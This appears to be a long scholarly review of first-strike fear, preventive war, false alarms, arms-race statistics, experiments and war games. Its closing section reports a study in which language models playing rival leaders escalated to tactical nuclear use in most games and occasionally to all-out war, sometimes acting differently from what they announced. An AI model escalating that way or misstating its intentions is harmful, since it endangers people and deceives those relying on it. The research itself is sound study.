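The earlier figures suggested that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on their airfields. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because spy planes had found no sign of large deployments, but he would not make that evidence public. In 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the gap was in America's favour. That October the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles on submarines and 600 heavy bombers.

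The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had speeded up the missile programmes early in 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that February that there was no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Historians disagree over whether Kennedy ever believed his own claim of a gap, and over how far pressure from the Air Force and Congress influenced the final number. Khrushchev had bluffed to hide his weakness, and may have faced a larger American force as a result. Many historians think the exposure of this weakness was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

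The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had a large nuclear advantage. In *Prying the Bond that Ties*, Ruscoe (2019) studied American–Soviet confrontations between 1957 and 1967 and concluded that changes in nuclear forces sometimes altered the risk of war, but that the risk could also change without them.

### Preventive attacks that governments rejected

American officials considered striking the Soviet Union while it was still weak. Betts lists Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson among those who favoured an attack in the early 1950s. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's public call for one in August 1950, and the Air Force suspended Anderson soon after. Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the country had a duty to start a war while it could still win. In the winter of 1954–55 his National Security Council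 adopted a policy that ruled out preventive war.

The report for the Office of Net Assessment calls moral aversion to starting a war the most important reason for this restraint, consistent with Field's argument that self-interest alone cannot explain the nuclear peace. But there were also practical reasons. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that one was unlikely to force the Soviet Union to surrender. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is therefore weaker evidence of moral aversion than it first appears, because an attack would have meant a major war even without nuclear retaliation.

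The United States faced the same question about China ten years later. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be reckless, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, and that bombing would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later.

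Neither the Soviet Union nor China went on to use nuclear weapons. Betts points out that Stalin died within a few years of the proposals to attack him, and that by the early 1970s China was a tacit American ally against the Soviet Union. He finds no preventive war that was clearly worth fighting. His best candidate is a war that France could have fought in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and Germany was still weak, but no one at the time thought another war inevitable. A government that waits can benefit from changes it did not foresee, though it may also find that its rival has become too strong to stop.

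### Strikes on nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. He also expected the reactor to start up within months, after which an attack could spread radioactive material over the city. The start-up date gave Israel a reason to act quickly even though an Iraqi bomb was years away.

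Betts doubts the common view that the raid succeeded because it set Iraq back. A reactor alone is not enough to make a bomb, and it is not clear that Iraq was close to having a plant to separate plutonium or enrich uranium. Within a decade Iraq had developed the ability to enrich uranium. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that Iraq's weapons effort had been hesitant before the raid, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue a larger, secret programme. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq would otherwise have had a working reactor when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both sides depend on a guess about what Saddam would have done with Osirak intact.

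Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025. It called the attack pre-emptive and said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade fairly quickly. But American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon and its leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The Israeli and American governments both knew about the uranium, so they disagreed mainly about Iran's intentions. The attack was preventive in the terms used here, because Israel's stated reason was what Iran might soon be able to do.

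American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. President Trump said they had destroyed the sites completely. American military intelligence initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran then restricted international inspections, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, so the first strikes had not removed their reasons for using force.

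An attack can destroy buildings more easily than it can remove a country's knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon or its desire for one. If the attack also leads the country to hide its programme, the attacker will know less about future threats and may have to act on weaker evidence. Governments considered but rejected strikes on the Soviet Union and China, while Iraq and Iran were attacked. The most obvious difference is that Iraq and Iran were less able to retaliate, which suggests that governments are more willing to attack preventively when the opponent is weak.

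### Minutes to decide

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Under a launch-on-warning policy, officers have to check the sensor data within that time, which may leave the country's leader less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents can lead to war only through the decisions they trigger. He held that money spent on protecting missiles improves safety more than the same money spent on radar, because leaders whose missiles would survive an attack can wait for better evidence, and the other side knows this. He also noted that if a scare puts both sides on full alert, the first to relax exposes itself to attack, so they need a way to stand down together.

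The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, partly to relieve this pressure. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communications with the high command failed, authority to retaliate passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire rockets that, as they flew overhead, would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

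Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter could ignore an uncertain alarm, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Western writers often describe the system as a doomsday machine that needs no human decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said its designers had considered a fully automatic version but built one that kept people in the bunker. He also thought the system made a hasty launch less likely. That benefit depended on the Soviet leaders' confidence in it. Because they kept it secret, it could not deter an American attack aimed at killing them before they could respond.

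### Three false alarms

| Date | What operators saw | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet missile attack | Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Missile counts that kept changing, with 2s where there should have been zeros | A faulty computer chip | The figures made no sense, command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors showed no attack |
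| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One American missile launch, then four more | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile flames | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and ground radars later found nothing |

During the American false alarm of 1979, fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. During the 1980 alarm, bomber crews started their engines. But each alarm came from a fault in the systems between the sensors and the screens, so officers could disprove it by checking the original sensor data. The United States also had submarines at sea that would survive any attack, so it could still have retaliated if it had waited and the attack had been real.

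Petrov had less evidence, because the satellites themselves were wrong and ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He later said he had been far from sure. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. It is unknown whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say he did. He could not launch missiles himself, and officers above him would have had to believe the alarm and persuade the leadership to act on it.

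In all three cases people judged the alarm against what they thought a real attack would look like, an approach the earlier arithmetic on false alarms supports. This safeguard is weaker when an attack seems likely. It would also have failed if the false signal had looked more realistic, for example if the satellites had shown Petrov 500 missiles instead of five.

### Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a Western surprise attack since 1981, and under Soviet doctrine an exercise could be cover for such an attack. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

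Analysts disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported real alarm. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen an imminent danger of war and that much of the alarm was propaganda. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". But the historian Simon Miles (2020) found that Soviet officials followed the exercise closely, recognised that it was an exercise and did not prepare for war.

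The aircraft alert does not settle the dispute, because it could have been a precaution by local commanders or a sign of fear in Moscow. Historians have found no record of Soviet leaders debating an imminent attack. The 1990 review credited Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe, with a fortunate decision. When he saw the Soviet activity, he advised against raising the American alert, although he did not know how the Soviets might be interpreting the exercise. In Schelling's terms, this broke the cycle in which each side's precautions raise the other's fear. Whether that cycle would otherwise have led to war depends on how frightened the Soviets were.

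### Motive and frequency

Case studies establish motives best when documents survive from before a decision. The Chinese case is fairly clear because officials wrote down the option, its expected benefits and their reasons for rejecting it. The evidence for German motives in 1914 is less reliable because some of it comes from men defending themselves after Germany lost the war. Even with good records, historians may not be able to separate two motives that supported the same action at the same time.

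Readers cannot infer from these cases how often fear of being attacked leads to war, because historians mostly study crises that ended in war or seemed to come close. Suppose leaders feared a first strike before nine out of ten wars, but also in 90 out of 100 crises that ended peacefully. An observer could not then use that fear to predict which crises lead to war. Betts reports a count of only three pre-emptive wars in the twentieth century, so leaders may fear an attack far more often than they attack because of that fear.

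Similarly, every known false alarm ended without a launch, but there are too few cases to show that the danger was small. If each of the three alarms had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 30 percent chance that all of them ended peacefully. A better estimate would need a full list of alarms, including minor ones and those that governments still keep secret.

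## Statistical studies of offence, arms races and war

Political scientists have also counted wars to try to estimate how often fear of attack leads to war. Most start from the Correlates of War project, a database of wars between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths.

### How many wars are pre-emptive

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter searched the interstate wars since 1816 for any that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. He concluded that pre-emptive wars almost never happen.

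Lindley (2006) arrived at a much higher figure in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. He sorted 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 by whether database coders had labelled each side "revisionist", meaning it wanted to change the existing order, or "status quo", meaning it did not. He assumed that a status quo state would attack a revisionist one only out of fear.

| Attacker | Target | Wars | Pre-emptive or preventive? |
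|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Status quo | Status quo | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Status quo | 53 | No |

The 15 clearest cases make up 19 percent of the 79 wars, and adding the 11 doubtful ones raises the share to 33 percent. To choose a figure in between, Lindley reasoned that frightened states often have to attack when they are weak, while ambitious ones can wait until they are strong. Attackers had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power in the 15 clear cases, against 70 percent in the 53 wars of ambition. The average for the doubtful cases fitted a mixture of eight frightened attackers and three ambitious ones. Adding those eight to the 15 clear cases gives 23 wars, or 29 percent.

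This reasoning fits pre-emption better than prevention. A state that fears decline has the most reason to attack while it is still stronger, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. Lindley's power test would count such an attack as a war of ambition.

Much of the gap between 3 wars and 23 comes from definitions. Reiter counted only pre-emptive wars, but Lindley could not separate these from preventive wars because the databases do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. Lindley also inferred motives from the coders' labels, whereas Reiter judged each war from its history.

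As a result, the two lists hardly overlap. In Lindley's data, the First World War is neither pre-emptive nor preventive, because the coders named Austria-Hungary as both the attacker and the revisionist. The data record the Korean War as a single war that North Korea began, so China's decision to enter it does not appear. The 1967 war counts as a clear case if Israel is the initiator, but one of the two databases Lindley used lists Syria instead.

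The coding also produces some odd results. The Vietnam War counts as pre-emptive or preventive because the coders labelled North Vietnam revisionist and the United States the initiator. Under the strict rules of one database, Poland counts as having started the Second World War. Lindley left such cases unchanged, partly to avoid suspicion of adjusting the data, and expected the errors in each direction to cancel out. But they may not, because if coders tend to call a state revisionist because it attacked, his method will miss wars that began out of fear.

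Lindley's figures are compatible with Reiter's claim that pre-emptive wars are rare, since nearly all of Lindley's 23 cases could be preventive. They are weaker evidence for Lindley's finding that such wars have become more common. The share of clear cases rose from about 15 percent of wars before 1901 (5 of 32) to 30 percent after 1945 (7 of 23), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Both counts leave out crises that ended peacefully, so they can't measure how much a first-strike advantage adds to the risk of war. They also don't measure the indirect effect in Fearon's bargaining model, where even a small first-strike advantage makes other causes of war more dangerous.

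### Whether attackers win

If striking first usually brought a large advantage, one might expect attackers to win most of their wars. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* found that initiators won 55 percent of the same 79 wars, including over 70 percent of those before 1900 but only a third of the 23 after 1945. Assuming that states start wars intending to win, Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has become more common.

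The pattern is different for great powers. Wang and Ray (1994) studied great-power wars since 1495 and found that initiators' success rate rose from 53 percent in the eighteenth century to 74 percent in the nineteenth, then fell only to 67 percent in the twentieth. Most of the wars since 1945 in Lindley and Schildkraut's data involved smaller states, which may explain much of the difference.

Success rates are a poor measure of first-strike advantage. A state that attacks and loses might have lost more by waiting. It may also want something other than victory, as Egypt's President Sadat probably did in 1973, when he hoped that even a limited war would bring enough international pressure on Israel to return territory.

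### War in Europe since 1648

To test offence–defence theory, researchers have to decide when attack was easier, which is hard. In the nineteenth century, for example, better roads and railways let armies move faster, while breech-loading rifles helped soldiers hold their ground, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, used the length and decisiveness of wars between roughly equal opponents to judge whether attack or defence had the advantage. He took long, indecisive wars as a sign that defence had it and short, decisive wars as a sign that attack did.

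By this measure, defence was strong between 1648 and 1789. An army that marched past a fortress exposed its supply line, so most generals felt lucky to complete one or two sieges a year. Napoleon's mass armies ended that kind of warfare, and European wars over the next century were usually short. Fearon compared the two periods using the political scientist Jack Levy's catalogue of great-power wars.

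| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Wars were less frequent when attack was easier, and those involving a great power killed fewer soldiers on average, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. At the earlier rate, great powers would have fought each other about 14 times between 1815 and 1913, but they fought only four times. Such a large drop is very unlikely to be chance. Its cause is harder to establish because the two periods also differed in their diplomacy, their economies and the basis on which rulers claimed authority.

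Fearon also found two pieces of evidence in favour of the theory. Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to conquer a country that has them, and by his count the great powers had not fought each other for about 50 years after the weapons were invented. The theory also predicts that distant states will fight less, because distance makes attack harder, and 59 of 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water.

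Neither fact is decisive. Great-power wars had been growing rarer since 1495, and Europe had already gone long periods without a serious one, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about than distant states.

Fearon explains the peaceful nineteenth century with his argument that easy conquest makes governments more careful. In his numerical example, two states divide a region, and each cares more about keeping its last territory than about gaining extra. If a war would give one side everything at even odds, each state would accept as little as 25 percent of the region to avoid fighting. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that left each with half were equally likely, each would insist on at least 32 percent. A higher risk of total defeat leaves more room for a deal.

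The fate of rulers supports this explanation. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that covered wars between 1815 and 1975, in which 44 percent of governments that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years. Britain, which the Channel protected from invasion, also fought more than twice as many wars after 1815 as Germany, which had the most exposed borders of any great power. Many of Britain's wars were on the edges of its empire, where defeat would not bring an enemy army to London.

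The wars that took place may be a misleading measure of the balance between offence and defence. If nineteenth-century rulers started only the wars they expected to win quickly, those wars would have been short even if technology favoured the defence. The rise in attackers' success rate after 1800 fits this possibility, and also fits Fearon's own account, in which rulers with more to lose demanded better odds before attacking.

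### Other tests of the balance

Van Evera found much stronger support for the theory. He compared periods in Europe since 1789, ancient China and United States history, judging how easy conquest was in each and how easy leaders thought it was. He concluded that war was more common when conquest was easy or seemed so. In his account, Europe was peaceful after 1815 partly because conservative governments gave up mass armies, which depended on popular support, and partly because Britain was ready to oppose an aggressor.

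Commenting on an earlier version of this study, Fearon objected that Britain's diplomacy explained most of the result. Van Evera counts such diplomacy as part of the offence–defence balance, and Fearon thinks this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. He also doubts that small armies made Europe safer from conquest, because governments had seen what a mass army could do, and a state that raised one while its neighbours kept small armies would have had a great advantage in attacking them.

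Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, tested a version of the theory based on technology alone, using data on great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She treated deterrence as a third category alongside offence and defence, so she did not have to classify nuclear weapons as defensive. Technology was a statistically significant predictor of both attack and conquest. Her data include the nuclear peace, which helps the theory, but not the wars of 1648 to 1789, on which Fearon's main objection depends.

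In *Offense-defense theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) tested whether the overall offence-defence balance in the international system predicted the number of wars and smaller military disputes, and whether it did so better than other explanations. They found reason to doubt the theory, while some of the competing explanations had real explanatory power.

A single offence-defence balance for the whole world may leave out what matters to a particular pair of states. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for two specific opponents, because geography and each side's forces affect how much an attack would cost. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that technology explains the total amount of war than against the claim that it makes a particular confrontation more dangerous.

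### Arms races and escalation

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) reported one of the strongest correlations in the study of war, between arms races and the escalation of disputes to war. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending before each dispute and counted a high result as an arms race. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with different rules.

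| | Disputes | Disputes that became wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace: after an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Wallace: no arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |
| Diehl: after a mutual build-up | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Diehl: no mutual build-up | 74 | 10 | 14% |

Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so a war of three allies against two enemies became six cases. As Erich Weede and other critics pointed out, most of his escalations came from the two world wars. Because he multiplied the two states' rates of arming, a pair could also score high when one state was arming quickly and the other hardly at all. Diehl combined the pairs that belonged to the same dispute, and counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years.

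Diehl's results show at most a weak link between military build-ups and war, but they rest on only 12 cases. If one of the three build-ups that led to war had ended peacefully, the share leading to war would have fallen from 25 to 17 percent, close to the 14 percent for other disputes.

Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing different measures of a build-up on the same set of disputes. She found that before 1945 mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, though far from certain. She also noticed that Diehl's method could miss a delayed effect, because some states that had been arming settled one dispute peacefully and then went to war within a few years. After 1945 the link disappeared among the major powers, perhaps because nuclear weapons made them more careful.

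These studies looked only at disputes, so they could not show whether arms races make disputes more likely. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) instead looked for arms races among rival states, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals that had been in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to fight wars.

The link may not be causal, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. If two countries are already heading for war over a province, their spending will predict the war without having caused it, and limiting their weapons would not settle the dispute. Wallace, Diehl and Sample also relied mainly on military spending, which does not distinguish border forts from bombers. Their results cannot show whether arms races are more dangerous when the weapons favour attack.

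### Few wars, hindsight and selection

Great-power wars are too rare for researchers to tell many possible causes apart. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average at about one a decade over the past five centuries, with only three in the twentieth century. Fearon, using Levy's earlier catalogue, counted five in that century. With so few wars, including or excluding one or two can change the apparent trend.

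Researchers also judge the technology of the time knowing how each war turned out. An observer in 1913 who applied Fearon's measure to the previous century of European wars would have concluded that attack had the advantage, but the First World War soon showed otherwise. A study that uses the real balance between attack and defence, as the war revealed it, can therefore give a different result from one that uses what leaders had reason to believe beforehand.

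The most difficult problem is selection, because states that see a first-strike danger may act to remove it. Suppose a new weapon raises the yearly chance of war between two states from 1 percent to 5 percent if they leave their forces exposed. If four out of five pairs of states protect their forces and return to 1 percent, the average chance is 1.8 percent. A researcher who compared the years before and after the weapon appeared would find that the average risk had slightly less than doubled, although it had risen fivefold for the pairs that left their forces exposed.

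Fearon thinks something like this may have happened after Napoleon. The European powers understood what mass armies could do, and may have tacitly kept their forces small because each knew its rivals would match any build-up. Van Evera accepts that states cooperate more closely against aggressors when conquest is easy, but believes the other effects of easy conquest outweigh this one.

Selection can also make offensive weapons look more dangerous than they are. Governments that already intend to attack will buy weapons suited to attacking, so such weapons may be common before wars that would have happened without them.

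## Experiments and war games

Experiments avoid the selection problem in the historical statistics because researchers decide which players are exposed to attack. For example, researchers can take away one player's ability to attack and see whether the other still strikes.

### Striking a stranger for money

In 2013 Simunović, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced the pre-emptive strike game, in which a player can pay to harm a stranger before the stranger does the same. The version in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* gives two players 3,000 yen each (about $27) and 15 seconds to click a red button. If neither clicks, both keep their money. Otherwise the first to click pays 700 yen and the other player loses more. The instructions avoid words such as "attack" and "defense".

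Striking never earns money and can only prevent a larger loss, so a player who trusts the other should wait. Some players might strike out of fear and others out of spite. Researchers also run a version in which the partner cannot strike, to tell these motives apart. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57 percent of players struck when both could, and 32 percent did when the partner could not.

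The 24-point difference is a fair estimate of how much fear raised the rate of striking. Players who struck a harmless partner may have acted out of spite, curiosity or confusion. If the same share of players would have struck for those reasons in the ordinary game, where both could strike, those reasons account for more than half of the strikes in that game.

A second game adds a blue button, which protects the player without harming the partner.

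| | Both can strike | Partner cannot strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Red button only:** strikes | 57% | 32% |
| **Red and blue buttons:** strikes | 13% | 17% |
| Protects itself | 46% | 11% |
| Waits | 41% | 72% |

When the blue button was available, threatened players struck no more often than unthreatened ones. Most frightened players wanted protection and harmed their partner only when they had no other way to get it. This supports Jervis's argument that states are safer when they can defend themselves with weapons that threaten no one. But 11 percent of players bought protection against a partner who could not hurt them, so some players probably clicked because they misunderstood the game or felt an urge to do something.

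*War or Peace?* repeated the two-button game with American, Chinese and Japanese players. In each country, more than half of those who had struck switched to the blue button when they could, whatever the other player's nationality. Chinese and Japanese players were more likely to keep striking against each other than against Americans, but only 15 percent of the Chinese players and 24 percent of the Japanese did so. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) found no such difference among 176 players divided into artificial groups, so the difference may depend on a real rivalry.

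Governments usually decide in groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that strikes were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected players to strike most often at groups, because earlier studies had found that groups inspire fear. A possible reason for the result is that the two sides' attacks were not equally effective, so it may reflect unequal power more than group decisions.

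In Schelling's basic game, fear either changes nothing or makes both sides attack. The laboratory results fall between these outcomes, perhaps because real players differ in how much risk they will accept and cannot tell how dangerous their partner is. Players were also influenced by more than calculation, since those given the hormone vasopressin struck more often than those given salt water.

### Arming before striking

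In Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Arms Races and Conflict* (2021), players earn money over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's ability to earn and leaves the victim unable to strike back. Players were better at keeping the peace when they had similar numbers of weapons. Weapons also deterred attack better when neither player could see the other's stock, presumably because a player could not be sure of having more.

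Fearon's model of arming supports the opposite policy, since better monitoring lets both states stop building weapons at a lower level. The two results concern different dangers. Secrecy can discourage a state that would attack if it knew it was ahead, but it can also lead a worried rival to build too many weapons, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

*The Costs of Conflict* tested whether more destructive weapons make people more peaceful. Players who met repeatedly chose how heavily to arm and then whether to fight or cooperate. In some games a fight always destroyed the same amount, and in others it destroyed more if the players had armed more. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when arming made fights more destructive. This fits Fearon's bargaining model, in which a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.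 The experiment did not test what happens when the side that strikes first can avoid most of the damage.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

War games give teams a detailed crisis to manage and more time than laboratory experiments, in which players risk a few dollars on a decision that takes seconds. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same war game with 580 players in 115 teams to study how cyber weapons might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

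Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in one of the country's regions and taken control there. In a second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each, and the game took about three hours.

The organisers assigned the teams at random to four groups. Some teams had an exploit, a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system. It would probably work, and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Other teams had a vulnerability, which meant the neighbour had the same kind of access to theirs. The remaining teams had both or neither.

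| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

In the game, no team with only a vulnerability fired early, although many strategists expect a country to do so if it fears losing control of its weapons. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear use, but some doubted that their weapons would work at all. A government that was sure it could fire today but feared it could not tomorrow would have a stronger reason to fire early, and the game did not isolate that case.

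The exploit had more effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system. About half of the 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. The exploit might have left the neighbour briefly unable to retaliate, so it created a first-strike advantage that neither side's missiles or bombers had provided.

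Having a vulnerability of their own deterred some teams from using the exploit, but only in the first, milder scenario. There, 45 percent of teams with only the exploit used it, and teams with both were about half as likely to. In the second scenario, teams with both were slightly more likely to use it than teams with the exploit alone. Some feared the neighbour was about to attack and hoped to disable its weapons first. Players often saw a cyberattack as less provocative than an air strike because it was harder to trace, although a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might not see it that way.

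Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The two briefings expressed uncertainty in nearly the same words, but players trusted the exploit more than they worried about the vulnerability. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the behaviour of teams that had an exploit, because the organisers had told those teams it would probably work.

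The exploit was also stronger than a real one is likely to be. Schneider and colleagues designed it as a worst case and acknowledge that it would work only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Schneider (2026) later argued that the structure of a network determines what a cyberattack on it can achieve, and that centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

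Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be. But no opponent responded to the plans, so the game could not show whether one side's precautions would have frightened the other into attacking.

Some teams with a vulnerability tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or an automatic system. One told its commanders to fire after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour of this order. Schneider and colleagues describe such plans but do not report how many teams made them. The plans reduce the pressure to strike first, because retaliation no longer depends on the network, but a computer fault mistaken for a cyberattack could then start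 a nuclear war.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A country might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. Leaders who threaten a nuclear attack may back down because carrying it out could be suicidal. That risk would not stop a machine unless its designers programmed it to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automating a threat makes its targets take it more seriously.

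Researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of parliament later that year. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The warning is vague at first, but in a second version he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO disobeys. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order.

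In the first survey, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 percent. If a machine would decide whether to launch, participants put the chance of a Russian launch about 12 percentage points higher on average, and 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11 percent otherwise.

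The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which favoured this result. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence from the later surveys. In all three surveys they still found some evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective, though they describe it as somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident.

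If the effect is real, a government might automate its weapons earlier than it otherwise would, to win a confrontation. It would have to convince its rival that the system was switched on, which the survey assumed. Soviet leaders never got this benefit from Perimeter because they kept it secret.

The survey also didn't ask participants about attacking Russia's nuclear forces first, only whether they supported or opposed defending Estonia. This omission matters because, as Schelling's models imply, a threat that frightens one government into giving way could frighten another into attacking.

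### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

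| Highest level | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, or above | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or above | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Three occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports a figure of 95 percent for two different results, so it is easy to misquote. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, and he reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent. The second figure may be too high because it appears to count every action at or above a certain level, and two of the options above that level are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side threatened a strategic strike when neither had yet used a nuclear weapon.

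All-out war was much rarer, and Gemini was the only model to choose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. In games without one, GPT-5.2 usually stopped short of tactical nuclear use and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it always reached tactical nuclear use and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. A deadline gives the losing side a reason to gamble, because waiting means certain defeat. Fearon's declining state faces a similar choice.

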